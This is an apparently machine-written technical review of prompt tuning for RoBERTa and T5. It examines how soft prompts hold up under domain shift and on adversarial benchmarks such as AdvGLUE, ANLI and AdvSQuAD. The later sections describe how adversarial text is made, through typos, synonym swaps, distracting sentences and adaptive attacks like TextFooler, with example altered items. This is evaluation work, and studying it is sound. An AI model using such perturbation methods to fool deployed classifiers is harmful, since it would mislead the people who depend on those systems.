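# How Prompt-Tuned Language Models Perform on Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Data

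## What prompt tuning is and what counts as a robustness test

Prompt tuning adapts a pretrained language model to one task, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable, without changing the model's weights. Training produces a short sequence of input vectors, called a soft prompt, which is placed in front of every text the model processes. The method does well on ordinary benchmarks but much worse on text that somebody has altered to fool a model. Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, tuned prompts for two fairly small models, RoBERTa (125 million parameters) and T5 (223 million), and reached accuracies of about 90% or better on three standard tasks. On adversarial versions of those tasks, the same prompts scored between 37% and 60%. Each task has only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%, yet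 RoBERTa scored lower than that on all three tasks and T5 on one. These low scores are odd because a model whose answers were simply unrelated to the text should score near 50%.

### Training a prompt and nothing else

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each token in a table of embeddings. A written instruction placed before the text goes through the same lookup, so it can only give the model vectors that are already in the table. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, removed that restriction. Their prompt is a block of numbers that training sets directly and that need not correspond to any word.

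1. Embed the n tokens of the input. This gives a matrix X with n rows and e columns, where e is the width of the model.
2. Put a trainable matrix P, with p rows and e columns, on top of X. The result, written [P; X], has p + n rows.
3. Run the frozen model on [P; X] and take the probability it assigns to the correct answer Y, that is, Pr(Y | [P; X]).
4. Use backpropagation to work out how that probability would change with each entry of P, and shift P a little in the direction that raises it.

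If the loss is L = −log Pr(Y | [P; X]), the last step in its simplest form is P ← P − η ∂L/∂P, where η is the step size. The gradient must pass back through the whole model to reach P, but the model's own weights don't change. Prompt tuning therefore reduces the number of trained parameters, but not the training time. Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, found that prompt tuning takes considerably longer to converge than updating all the weights.

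The saving in parameters is very large, though. Ackermann and Ohmer used prompts of 100 vectors, and both of their models have a width of 768, so each prompt has 100 × 768 = 76,800 numbers. That is about 0.06% of RoBERTa's parameter count and 0.03% of T5's. The share is even smaller for larger models. In an example from Lester and colleagues, a five-vector prompt for the largest T5 has 20,480 trainable numbers, while the model has 11 billion parameters.

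A soft prompt is hard to interpret. When Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary words nearest to each learned vector, they found tight clusters of related words ("entirely", "completely", "totally"), but the prompts made little sense as sequences. Nobody can predict from reading a prompt how it will perform on unfamiliar text, so it has to be tested.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so each task needs its own copy of the model. Prefix tuning keeps the weights frozen, as prompt tuning does, but adds learned vectors at every layer. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (Li, Su and Collier, 2025) describes these as pairs of keys and values, the two kinds of vector that a transformer's attention mechanism looks up. In a 12-layer encoder of width 768, a prefix of 100 positions comes to 12 × 2 × 76,800 = 1,843,200 numbers, or 24 times the size of the prompt above. A prefix also fixes its activations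 at every layer whatever the input, whereas a soft prompt is fixed only at the input layer, and the model recomputes its representation at each later layer based on the text.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) learns a correction to a weight matrix W as a product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the adapted model uses W + BA in place of W. For a 768 by 768 matrix, which has 589,824 entries, a rank-8 correction needs only 2 × 8 × 768 = 12,288 trainable numbers. LoRA trains about as few parameters as prompt tuning, but it changes the function the model applies to its input rather than the input itself.

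Lester and colleagues predicted from this that prompt tuning should hold up better when the domain changes, because a prompt that cannot change the model's general knowledge of language has less room to memorise the accidental regularities of one training set, such as a word that happens to go with one label. Their experiments mostly supported the prediction, and *From Weights to Activations* (2026), which rates adaptation methods against a list of criteria, still gives soft prompts a plus for generalisation based on that 2021 result. But the argument concerns only what the prompt learns during tuning. If the frozen weights themselves respond badly to some kinds of text, there is no obvious reason why a prompt placed in front of them should correct that.

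### From the model's output to a class label

RoBERTa and T5 have different architectures and produce answers differently. One example input is a film review sentence that begins "The primitive force of this film seems to bubble up", which human annotators labelled positive.

RoBERTa is an encoder-only model that takes in the whole input at once and was pretrained to fill in blanked-out words. Su and colleagues, whose code Ackermann and Ohmer build on, therefore put a blank in front of the soft prompt and have the model fill it. RoBERTa assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but the procedure compares only the two label words, "positive" and "negative", and picks the likelier one. If "positive" gets 3% and "negative" gets 1%, the answer is "positive", even though the other 96% is spread over irrelevant words.

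T5 is an encoder-decoder model. The encoder processes the prompt and the review together, and the decoder then generates text. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced T5, treats every task as generating text from text, so the model classifies a review by generating the word for its class. The decoder could also generate a word that matches no class, such as "hamburger", the paper's example. The paper counts such an output as wrong, although its fully fine-tuned models never produced one.

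Lester and colleagues found that some mid-sized frozen T5 models, tuned by prompt alone and without further pretraining, never learned to output a valid label on many tasks and so scored 0%. They copied parts of the input or wrote nothing. Those scores are little evidence of whether the model can tell a positive review from a negative one. Su and colleagues avoid the problem by ranking the label words for T5, as they do for RoBERTa, so every example gets one of the permitted answers. Assuming that Ackermann and Ohmer kept this rule along with the rest of the code, their low scores come from choosing the wrong label rather than failing to produce one.

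### The tasks, and two ways of making them harder

The tasks come from GLUE, a collection of nine English language-understanding tasks built from existing datasets (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018). Four of them are relevant here.

- SST-2 asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.
- QQP asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing.
- MRPC asks whether two sentences from online news are paraphrases of each other.
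- QNLI pairs a question with a sentence from Wikipedia and asks whether the sentence contains the answer.

A prompt tuned on one of these datasets is first tested on held-out examples from the same dataset, called the clean data. A good score shows that the prompt has learned the dataset, but not necessarily the task. There are two quite different ways to test whether it has learned the task.

One way to test robustness is to use out-of-distribution data, which poses the same kind of task but comes from another source, domain or format. For instance, a prompt tuned on QQP can be run unchanged on MRPC. The task is still to decide whether two texts mean the same thing, but the texts are now statements by journalists instead of questions from the public. Nobody picked the MRPC pairs with a model in mind, so any difficulty they cause is a by-product of this difference.

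Adversarial data are examples that someone has written or altered so that models get them wrong but people still get them right. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark usually called AdvGLUE, includes the film review quoted above with one letter changed, so that the force of the film now seems to "bybble" up. A human reader takes this for a typing error, but the attacked models changed their label from positive to negative.

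The altered review has the same source, subject and length as the training reviews and differs from the original by a single character. In that respect it is much closer to the training data than a news sentence is to a Quora question. But AdvGLUE includes only the alterations that fooled the attackers' models, out of many tried. A score on such a set therefore measures how far the model under test shares those models' weaknesses, not how often it would fail on ordinary misspelt reviews. Good results on one kind of test don't imply good results on the other, and a single score for "generalisation" can hide a large gap between them.

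Li (2025) reports in *DRO-InstructZero* that prompts made of ordinary words and chosen for a large language model by automatic search also often perform worse under distribution shift and adversarial evaluation. Li attributes this to the search optimising average performance on a single distribution of examples. Prompt tuning does the same, but it searches over vectors instead of words.

### Chance level and majority rate

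An accuracy of 45% or 59% is hard to interpret without a baseline, and there are two natural ones. Chance level is the expected accuracy of uniform random guessing. With two classes it is 50%, however many examples each class has, because every guess has an even chance of being right. The majority rate is the accuracy of always predicting the most common label in the test set, which is that label's share of the examples. It equals chance level when the classes are balanced and exceeds it otherwise.

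SST-2 and QNLI are close to balanced, but the paraphrase tasks are not. Wang, Singh and colleagues report that 63% of the pairs in QQP are negative and 68% of those in MRPC are positive. As a control, Su and colleagues gave the base-sized RoBERTa random prompts without any training, and it scored 36.8% on QQP and 68.0% on MRPC. The label words for both tasks are "true" and "false", and a model that answered "true" every time would get almost exactly these scores, so the untrained model probably has no ability at either task. A model can therefore score well below 50% without any adversarial attack if it always gives the same answer and most of the test examples have the other label.

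The same check works on the adversarial sets. Ackermann and Ohmer used the public development portion of AdvGLUE, for which Wang, Xu and colleagues list the label counts:

| Test set | Labels | Chance level | Majority rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSST-2 | 72 negative, 76 positive | 50% | 51.4% |
| AdvQNLI | 74 true, 74 false | 50% | 50.0% |
| AdvQQP | 46 not equivalent, 32 equivalent | 50% | 59.0% |

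The choice of baseline hardly matters on AdvSST-2 and AdvQNLI, but it changes how to interpret both models' results on AdvQQP. Answering "equivalent" to all 78 pairs would score 41.0%, and answering "not equivalent" to all of them would score 59.0%. RoBERTa's average of 37.2% is below both, so giving the same answer every time cannot fully explain it. T5's average of 59.2% is nine points above chance but only 0.2 points above always answering "not equivalent", so it is little evidence that T5 can still recognise a paraphrase.

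## Tuning the prompts on clean data and testing them under domain shift

A poor score on adversarial data is evidence of fragility only if the same prompt does well on clean data. A robustness test therefore starts with tuning the prompt on clean data. The experimenter chooses the prompt's length and starting values, how many prompts to train, and which checkpoint (a saved state of the prompt during training) to keep. These choices can change the results considerably in small models.

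### Prompt length, starting values and model size

Lester and colleagues varied the setup one element at a time on five sizes of T5, from Small to XXL (11 billion parameters). The tasks came from SuperGLUE, a collection of eight difficult language-understanding tasks. They trained each prompt for 30,000 steps, with 32 examples per step, and ran every configuration three times.

They tried prompts of 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 vectors. For most model sizes, a single vector did badly, 20 did much better, and more than 20 added little. Going past 100 seemed to hurt the larger models slightly. XXL did well with a single vector, which for that model is just 4,096 trainable numbers.

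The prompts started from random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, the embeddings of common words, or the embeddings of the class labels (with common words filling any leftover positions). Class labels worked best and random numbers worst. The gaps were large in small models and disappeared at the XXL size.

Scores also rose steadily with model size, and at XXL prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE. Results at XXL therefore mostly reflect prompt tuning itself and depend less on the recipe than results from small models do.

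Ackermann and Ohmer used two small models, RoBERTa-base and T5-base. They took their settings from Su and colleagues: 100 prompt vectors, random starting values, and the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001. That prompt length is ample, but random starting values gave the worst results in Lester and colleagues' small models. On their conference poster, Ackermann and Ohmer list model size as a limitation and note that larger models might behave differently.

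They used five prompts per dataset. One came from Su and colleagues' code repository, and they trained the other four with different seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training). They needed several prompts because accuracy can depend heavily on the seed. For example, RoBERTa's accuracy on the news paraphrases of MRPC had a standard deviation of 5.9 points across the five, so a single prompt could easily have given a misleading figure.

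Lester and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best score on the development set. They also report their SuperGLUE scores on that set, which slightly inflates them. They were stricter in their domain-shift tests, where they chose the checkpoint on validation data from the training dataset before running it on the other datasets. Choosing it on the target data would have adapted the prompt to the shift they wanted to measure.

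### Frozen models that could not write a label

The mid-sized T5 models that scored 0% on many tasks failed because of how they were pretrained. T5 learns by span corruption, or filling gaps in a text. For example, the procedure cuts "for inviting" and "last" from the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week" and leaves a numbered placeholder in each gap. The model has to write each placeholder followed by the missing words, in order, and then a closing placeholder.

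A model trained only in this way has never received text without gaps as input, and it has learned to begin every output with a placeholder. Full fine-tuning easily removes this tendency because it can change the decoder's weights. Lester and colleagues suspected that removing it would be much harder with a prompt, which leaves those weights unchanged.

Their results fit this. With span corruption alone, the Small model outperformed Base, Large and XL, and only two of the five sizes worked well. Chance probably doesn't explain this, because the three runs at each size gave similar scores. They also put a placeholder before every correct answer to make the task look more like pretraining. This helped very little, so the tendency to start with a placeholder was probably not the whole problem.

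Further pretraining with a different objective did work. Lester and colleagues trained the model to continue a natural text from its beginning, for up to 100,000 steps, or a tenth of the original pretraining. Longer training generally helped more. This updates all the weights, but it only has to be done once. The model then stays frozen, and the same copy is used for every task. After this training, all five model sizes worked reliably. XXL improved only a little because it had already worked adequately with span corruption.

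Ackermann and Ohmer don't mention any such step for T5-base, yet prompt tuning still worked on most of their tasks, probably because they used a different release of the model from Lester and colleagues. Their parameter count of 223 million fits the original T5-base, which was pretrained on labelled tasks, including GLUE, as well as on gap-filling. Lester and colleagues started from a later release, T5.1.1, which was pretrained without any labelled task data. If Ackermann and Ohmer used the original release, their model had already been trained to output the labels, so its clean scores are not due to the prompts alone.

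### Clean accuracies

The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation over Ackermann and Ohmer's five prompts. The last column gives the accuracy of Su and colleagues' single prompt for the same RoBERTa model. IMDB and Movie Rationales contain full film reviews. In the two ethics datasets, the task is to judge whether a described action or claim is morally acceptable.

| Dataset | RoBERTa, Ackermann and Ohmer | T5, Ackermann and Ohmer | RoBERTa, Su and colleagues |
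|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 98.7 ± 2.6 | 94.0 ± 0.4 | 93.8 |
| IMDB | 90.4 ± 0.3 | 88.2 ± 0.2 | 89.9 |
| Movie Rationales | 74.1 ± 2.4 | 75.2 ± 1.4 | 79.2 |
| QQP | 87.1 ± 0.2 | 88.7 ± 1.1 | 86.9 |
| MRPC | 74.8 ± 5.9 | 77.5 ± 2.6 | 83.9 |
| QNLI | 90.4 ± 0.2 | 92.4 ± 0.2 | 90.5 |
| Ethics, deontology | 69.9 ± 2.0 | 66.3 ± 1.6 | 72.9 |
| Ethics, justice | 65.4 ± 1.6 | 59.1 ± 2.9 | 70.0 |

The two sets of RoBERTa results agree to within half a point on IMDB, QQP and QNLI, but the five-prompt averages are three to nine points lower on MRPC, Movie Rationales and the ethics datasets. The difference matters most on MRPC, where always answering "paraphrase" scores 68%. If the borrowed prompt also scored 83.9% in Ackermann and Ohmer's experiments, their four new prompts averaged 72.5%, not much better than that baseline.

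RoBERTa's 98.7 ± 2.6 on SST-2 looks wrong, though it appears in both Ackermann and Ohmer's preprint and the version published in 2024. With a mean of 98.7, the five runs are a total of 6.5 points below 100%, the maximum score. A standard deviation as large as 2.6 is possible only if one run accounts for nearly all of those points. That run must have scored about 94%, and the other four must have averaged at least 99.9%.

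The 94% is believable, since it is close to Su and colleagues' 93.8%, and one of the five prompts was theirs. The near-perfect scores are not believable, because Su and colleagues used the same method and reached only 96.0% with RoBERTa-large and 97.4% with the 11-billion-parameter T5. Overlap between training and test sentences or a mistake in the table could explain the near-perfect scores, but the paper doesn't include enough detail to tell. A clean baseline of about 94% is safer. The choice of baseline makes little difference to the adversarial comparison, because RoBERTa loses roughly 50 points from either one.

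Ackermann and Ohmer had also planned to use RTE, a GLUE task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, together with its adversarial version. They dropped both because their prompts reached only 55% to 60% on the clean data, where chance level is 50%. An attack could have lowered accuracy by only five to ten points before it reached chance, so the adversarial score would have been almost meaningless. Prompt tuning can work on RTE, since Lester and colleagues averaged 92.6% on it with five prompts for T5-XXL. T5's 59.1% on the justice dataset is also too low to be useful by the same standard, but Ackermann and Ohmer kept that dataset in the transfer tests.

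### Why freezing should help when the domain changes

Lester and colleagues argued for freezing the weights on the grounds that a prompt has less capacity to memorise the accidental cues of one training set. If they are right, prompt tuning and full fine-tuning should score about the same on clean data, but prompt tuning should score higher on other datasets, and its advantage should grow as those datasets differ more from the training set. A prompt can still overfit, because it is trained to use any cue that helps on the training set.

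### From SQuAD to six other question-answering sets

Lester and colleagues first tested domain shift on question answering. They tuned T5 on SQuAD, where each answer is a stretch of text in a Wikipedia passage, and ran it without further tuning on six other datasets. The scores are F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, with a maximum of 100.

| Dataset | Source of the texts | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning | Difference |
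|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (clean) | Wikipedia | 94.9 ± 0.2 | 94.8 ± 0.1 | −0.1 |
| TextbookQA | Textbooks | 54.3 ± 3.7 | 66.8 ± 2.9 | +12.5 |
| BioASQ | Biomedicine | 77.9 ± 0.4 | 79.1 ± 0.3 | +1.2 |
| RACE | Exams | 59.8 ± 0.6 | 60.7 ± 0.5 | +0.9 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 ± 0.1 | 88.8 ± 0.2 | +0.4 |
| DuoRC | Films | 68.9 ± 0.7 | 67.7 ± 1.1 | −1.2 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 ± 1.7 | 67.1 ± 1.9 | −1.8 |

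The two methods score practically the same on clean data, so their differences on the other datasets don't come from one having learned SQuAD better. On TextbookQA, prompt tuning's advantage is several times the spread between runs. Its losses on DuoRC and DROP are about as large as that spread and could be noise.

Prompt tuning is 2.0 points ahead on average across the six datasets, but 0.1 points behind when TextbookQA is excluded. The overall advantage therefore depends on TextbookQA alone, and why that dataset is so different is not clear from the scores.

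Lester and colleagues point out that the gains are larger where the domain shift is larger, and that DROP, where prompt tuning does worse, comes from Wikipedia, as SQuAD does. The pattern is weak, though, because RE also comes from Wikipedia and shows a small gain, while DuoRC is about films and shows a loss. The datasets also differ in more than the source of their texts. DROP's questions require operations such as counting and comparing, which training on SQuAD hardly teaches, so DROP may differ from SQuAD more than its domain suggests.

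Both methods also score much lower under domain shift. With prompt tuning, the score falls from 94.8 on SQuAD to 66.8 on TextbookQA and 60.7 on RACE. Freezing the weights substantially reduces the drop on one of the six out-of-domain datasets, but it doesn't come close to eliminating the drop on any of them except RE, where neither method loses much.

### Between questions and news sentences

The other test used two paraphrase tasks, QQP, which consists of Quora questions, and MRPC, which consists of news sentences. Prompts tuned on QQP reached 76.3% accuracy on MRPC, compared with 73.1% for full fine-tuning, a gap well beyond the variation between runs. With training on MRPC and testing on QQP, prompt tuning scored 75.4% and full fine-tuning 74.9%, a difference too small to show which method is better.

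On MRPC, prompt tuning was about eight points more accurate than always answering "paraphrase", and full fine-tuning was about five points more accurate. Lester and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of "paraphrase" answers that are correct with the share of real paraphrases the model finds. Always answering "paraphrase" gives an F1 of about 81 on MRPC, compared with 81.2 for full fine-tuning and 84.3 for prompt tuning. On QQP, where the majority rate is 63%, both methods beat that rate by about 12 points in accuracy, so both had learned something that carries over from news to questions.

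MRPC has about 3,700 training pairs and QQP about 364,000. According to the overfitting argument, freezing the model should help more when the training data are MRPC, because a model can memorise the accidental cues of a small dataset more easily. Lester and colleagues found the opposite, with a gain of 3.2 points after tuning on QQP and 0.5 after tuning on MRPC. This result doesn't support the argument, but it doesn't refute it either, because it comes from only two datasets, which differ in much besides size.

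### Moving a prompt to another dataset

Ackermann and Ohmer tested every prompt on each of their clean datasets and reported relative accuracy, which is the transferred prompt's accuracy on the target dataset divided by the accuracy of a prompt tuned on that dataset, averaged over the seeds. They found that prompts tend to transfer very well between datasets of the same type, such as two sentiment datasets, and concluded that prompt tuning is robust to domain shifts within a type of task.

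Relative accuracy overstates transfer because guessing alone can produce a high score. On the justice dataset, T5's own prompts score 59.1%, so a prompt that produced random answers would have a relative accuracy of 50 / 59.1 = 85%. For RoBERTa on MRPC, a prompt that always produced "paraphrase" would get 68 / 74.8 = 91%.

A fairer measure is the transferred prompt's gain over the best constant answer, as a share of the gain from a prompt tuned on the target. This share is (T − C) / (O − C), where T is the accuracy of the transferred prompt, O is that of the prompt tuned on the target, and C is that of the best constant answer. A share of 0% means the transferred prompt is no better than the constant answer, and 100% means it is as good as the prompt tuned on the target.

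*On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Understanding*, the first version of the paper by Su and colleagues, gives the accuracies needed for this calculation. They transferred prompts among 13 tasks on RoBERTa-base, the model that Ackermann and Ohmer used, with the same settings. The table below shows eight of these transfers. Both measures use the rounded accuracies, and C is 50% for the datasets with balanced classes.

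| Tuned on | Tested on | T | O | C | Relative accuracy | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Movie Rationales | 82 | 79 | 50 | 104% | 110% |
| Laptop reviews | SST-2 | 87 | 94 | 50 | 93% | 84% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 86 | 94 | 50 | 91% | 82% |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 74 | 90 | 50 | 82% | 60% |
| Justice | Deontology | 62 | 73 | 50 | 85% | 52% |
| Deontology | Justice | 59 | 70 | 50 | 84% | 45% |
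| MRPC | QQP | 67 | 87 | 63 | 77% | 17% |
| QQP | MRPC | 70 | 84 | 68 | 83% | 13% |

Sentiment prompts transfer well. A prompt tuned on laptop reviews reaches 87% on sentences about films, seven points below a prompt tuned on those sentences. On Movie Rationales, the prompt tuned on IMDB even beats the one tuned on Movie Rationales itself. Su and colleagues suggest this is because IMDB is the larger dataset.

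The paraphrase prompts barely transfer. Prompts moved from QQP to MRPC have about the same relative accuracy as prompts moved from SST-2 to IMDB, but they keep only 13% of the gain instead of 60%. Lester and colleagues got better transfer between QQP and MRPC with T5, so the poor transfer may come from this small RoBERTa model rather than from prompt tuning in general.

Each entry comes from a single prompt, however, and can change considerably with the setup. When Su and colleagues replaced the label words with numbers, transfer from MRPC to QQP fell from 67% to 52%, while transfer from SST-2 to IMDB rose from 74% to 85%. They were testing whether differences in label words explain why prompts mostly fail on tasks of a different type. An SST-2 prompt, for example, scores 52% on QNLI, which is close to guessing. Using the same labels for all tasks generally did not improve transfer between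 types.

A transferred prompt can also be the starting point for further tuning. On Movie Rationales, this matched the accuracy of ordinary prompt tuning in 1.5% of the training steps. The paraphrase tasks again benefited least. QQP needed slightly more steps than with a random start, and MRPC never reached the accuracy of ordinary prompt tuning.

None of these transfer tests includes a fully fine-tuned model, so they show that some prompts keep working on related data, but not that freezing the weights is the reason. Only Lester and colleagues' comparisons provide evidence on that question. They show a large gain on TextbookQA, a modest one from QQP to MRPC, and differences of less than two points in either direction on everything else.

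In the later version of their paper, Su and colleagues tried to predict which prompts will transfer. They ran each prompt through the model without any input text and recorded which neurons were active in the feed-forward parts of the top three layers. They then measured how much the active neurons of two prompts overlapped. The rank correlation between this overlap and transfer performance was 0.50 in RoBERTa-large and 0.37 in T5-XXL, where 1 would be a perfect match. The best measure based on the prompts' vectors alone reached 0.45 and 0.34. The slight advantage of the neuron measure gives modest support to their view that a prompt works by activating abilities the frozen model already has.

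## Choosing the adversarial test data

Datasets such as IMDB and MRPC existed before anyone used them to test a soft prompt, but adversarial data has to be made for the purpose. Whoever makes it must choose which models to attack, which alterations to allow and which results to keep, and the meaning of a low score depends on those choices.

Ackermann and Ohmer used three parts of AdvGLUE, a fixed collection mostly of examples that had already fooled RoBERTa and BERT, an older encoder-only model of very similar design. They could instead have used examples that people write to fool a live model, texts with a distracting sentence added, or a new attack on their own tuned prompts.

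### From GLUE to AdvGLUE

Wang, Xu and colleagues started from GLUE's development items. They took all 872 sentences for SST-2 and a sample of 1,000 pairs each for QQP and QNLI. They then applied 14 methods, of which five change words, three rephrase sentences, two add distracting text and four supply items written by people or from people's templates. The word changes and rephrasings went through these steps:

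1. Train three surrogate models on GLUE: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models.
2. Attack one surrogate by searching for an alteration that makes its answer wrong.
3. Keep the altered text only if it also fools the other two surrogates.
4. Discard it if more than 15% of its words have changed, which allows three words in a 20-word sentence. For rephrased sentences, keep those that an automatic similarity measure rates closest to the original.
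5. Show it to five annotators, and keep it only if at least four of them agree on a label and that label is the original one.

In one typo example from QNLI, the question is what the population of the Dutch Republic was before an emigration. The sentence breaks off just before the number, so it does not contain the answer, but splitting "huge" into "hu ge" made all three surrogates predict that it does.

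In a synonym example from QQP, one person asks how to get fit after putting on fat around the chest, and another asks why they are getting skinny instead of losing body fat. The surrogates classified the two questions as equivalent once "torso" replaced "chest".

The distraction example reuses the Dutch Republic pair, with correct spelling and a random web link after the question. The link also changed the surrogates' answer.

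Some of the synonyms fit poorly. One AdvSST-2 film review in the public release from Wang, Xu and colleagues reads "an uneven treat that bores fun at the democratic exercise", where the original presumably had "pokes". A reader can still tell that the review is favourable, but the item partly tests how well a model handles broken English.

### What the filters removed

The attack success rate is the share of a surrogate's correct answers that an attack turns into wrong ones. The table gives this rate before and after curation, averaged over the surrogates and eight attack methods. The last four columns show why curation removed successful alterations, as percentages of all successful alterations by the five word-changing methods.

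| Task | Success before | Success after | Did not fool the other surrogates | Changed too many words | Annotators disagreed | Annotators chose another label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 63.5 | 6.5 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| QQP | 42.3 | 2.0 | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| QNLI | 64.3 | 3.9 | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 |

The filters rejected about 90% of the successful alterations for SST-2 and 95% for QQP and QNLI. The breakdown by Wang, Xu and colleagues shows that most of the rejected examples never reached an annotator, because they failed to fool the other surrogates. AdvGLUE is therefore mainly a collection of weaknesses that BERT and RoBERTa share. The breakdown doesn't support the paper's summary that around 90% of the generated examples change the meaning or also mislead people.

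However, the annotators rejected many of the word-level alterations that reached step 5: 53% for SST-2, 68% for QQP and 70% for QNLI. Without their review, many of a model's "errors" would have been reasonable answers to texts whose meaning had changed.

Human accuracy on the curated examples is 87% for SST-2, 89% for QQP and 85% for QNLI. Wang, Xu and colleagues calculate it by picking one of the five annotators at random and comparing that person's answer with the majority. Since at least four of the five agree on every item, the result has to be around 80% or higher. The figures therefore confirm that the agreement rule worked, but they don't independently measure how well people do on the items.

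### Small sets with repeated sources

The public development sets have only 148 items each for AdvSST-2 and AdvQNLI and 78 for AdvQQP. Each item changes accuracy by 0.7 points on the two larger sets and 1.3 points on AdvQQP. If the items were independent, an accuracy near 50% would have a 95% margin of error of about 8 points on the larger sets and 11 on AdvQQP.

The items are not fully independent. Wang, Xu and colleagues put one tenth of the original GLUE items in the development set, about 87 sentences for SST-2, and used the rest for a hidden test set. AdvSST-2 has more items than that even without the human-written ones, so some must be different alterations of the same sentence, like the two versions of the Dutch Republic pair. The uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat larger than the margins above. Averaging over five prompts doesn't reduce it, because all five are tested on the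 same items.

Ackermann and Ohmer used the development sets because the submission system for the hidden test set would not have let them record neuron activations. AdvGLUE's website announced the release of the full test set in January 2024, which removes that obstacle. The release marks the attack method for each item and includes the unaltered GLUE items. The test set has 1,420 items for SST-2, 422 for QQP and 968 for QNLI, so a new study of prompt tuning can use five to ten times as much data as they did.

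However, the label shares differ between the two releases. The majority rate in the test set is 58% for SST-2, 70% for QQP and 59% for QNLI, compared with 51%, 59% and 50% in the development sets. An accuracy of 60% on QQP is slightly above the majority rate on the development set but ten points below it on the test set.

### Items that skipped the curation

The distraction and human-written items did not go through the curation. Wang, Xu and colleagues considered them valid by definition or already checked by other annotators, so they added a sample of them at the end. These items make up 34% of the SST-2 part of the test set, 37% of the QNLI part and 15% of the QQP part. The development sets should have similar shares.

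Evidence in the paper suggests that somebody tested whether these items fool the surrogates, although a literal reading is that nobody did, since the transfer check in step 3 is part of the curation. All the examples printed in the paper, including the distraction and human-written ones, fool all three surrogates. A fine-tuned BERT that was not a surrogate also scored only 24% on the distraction items, compared with 32% to 46% on the word-level attacks.

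A random link at the end of a question should not do more damage than an alteration that was found by a search and passed a transfer check. Wang, Xu and colleagues most likely kept only distraction items that fooled the surrogates and left this out of their description. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the 24% is an average over tasks and also includes items with a string of tautologies such as "and true is true", which may be much more confusing than a link. The annotated release could be used to check this by running a fine-tuned BERT on the distraction items and their unaltered originals.

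The question matters less for the human-written items, since some of them come from datasets designed to fool a model. Two of those datasets, ANLI and AdvSQuAD, are also alternatives to AdvGLUE.

### Writing new examples against a live model

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) introduced ANLI in *Adversarial NLI*. People write its test items from scratch. A writer gets a short passage and a label, and writes a statement that the passage supports, contradicts or leaves open, depending on the label. A model answers immediately. If it answers correctly, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round of collection and ten times in later rounds. When the model is wrong, two other people check the label, and if they disagree, a third decides.

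The development and test sets contain only confirmed model errors, so BERT, the target in round 1, scores 0% on that round's test set. Rounds 2 and 3 targeted groups of RoBERTa models, and the system picked one model from the group at random for each attempt. An item that fooled one model may not fool another, so these groups score above zero, but still well below the 33% expected by chance.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
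|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, target of round 1 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa with the same training data as that BERT | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| RoBERTa, target of round 2 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| RoBERTa, target of round 3 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 |

The top two rows show that scores depend heavily on which model the test items were written against. BERT and RoBERTa have the same training data for the task, and RoBERTa scores about four points higher on MNLI, an ordinary dataset for the same task. RoBERTa leads by 48 points on the items written against BERT, but trails by 3.5 and 6.7 points on those written against RoBERTa.

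Nie and colleagues take the RoBERTa groups' low scores as a sign that the writers found weaknesses in the whole model class, not just in one trained copy. The table fits that reading, since the RoBERTa in the second row was not a target and still does badly in rounds 2 and 3. These scores don't measure how often the models fail on ordinary text. In round 2, only 8% of the statements people wrote caused confirmed errors, even though the writers were paid to cause them.

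ANLI tests whether a model can understand new statements that people wrote to be difficult. It has no original texts to compare them with, so it cannot test whether a small change to a familiar text causes the model to make mistakes. ANLI also has three labels, so a prompt tuned on QNLI, which has two, cannot be applied to it directly.

### Adding a distracting sentence

AdvSQuAD leaves the original text intact and adds a sentence at the end. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) created these sentences from questions in SQuAD, the Wikipedia question-answering dataset. They first changed each question's key words, so "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about NBC and foreign distribution. They then turned the new question into a statement with a made-up answer: "The NBC division of Central Park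 handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed sentences that contradicted the true answer.

The design has two versions. AddOneSent adds one of the approved sentences at random, without testing it on a model. AddSent tries up to five approved sentences on the model under test and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. The four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely had an average F1 of about 76 on the original paragraphs, 43 with AddOneSent and 31 with AddSent. About three quarters of the AddSent drop therefore comes from adding a distracting sentence, and the rest from choosing the sentence based on the model's answers. AdvGLUE doesn't allow this comparison because it has no matching set of unselected alterations.

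People's scores fell from 92.6 to 89.2 on AddOneSent and to 79.5 on AddSent. Jia and Liang attribute much of the larger drop to ordinary mistakes, since taking the worst of several attempts lowers anyone's score.

A low score here means that a model confuses a sentence that answers the question with one that only shares words with it. Most AdvGLUE items test for nearly the opposite weakness, in which the model changes its answer although the meaning has stayed the same. The QNLI part of AdvGLUE also includes some AdvSQuAD items, such as a question about the date of the Super Bowl paired with a sentence about the "Champ Bowl", so its overall score mixes the two weaknesses.

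### Attacking the tuned prompt itself

The fixed sets are limited because they were all built without the model under test. An adaptive attack uses that model to create new examples. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents one such attack, TextFooler, which needs only the model's answers and confidence scores. TextFooler is also one of the word-level methods used to build AdvGLUE.

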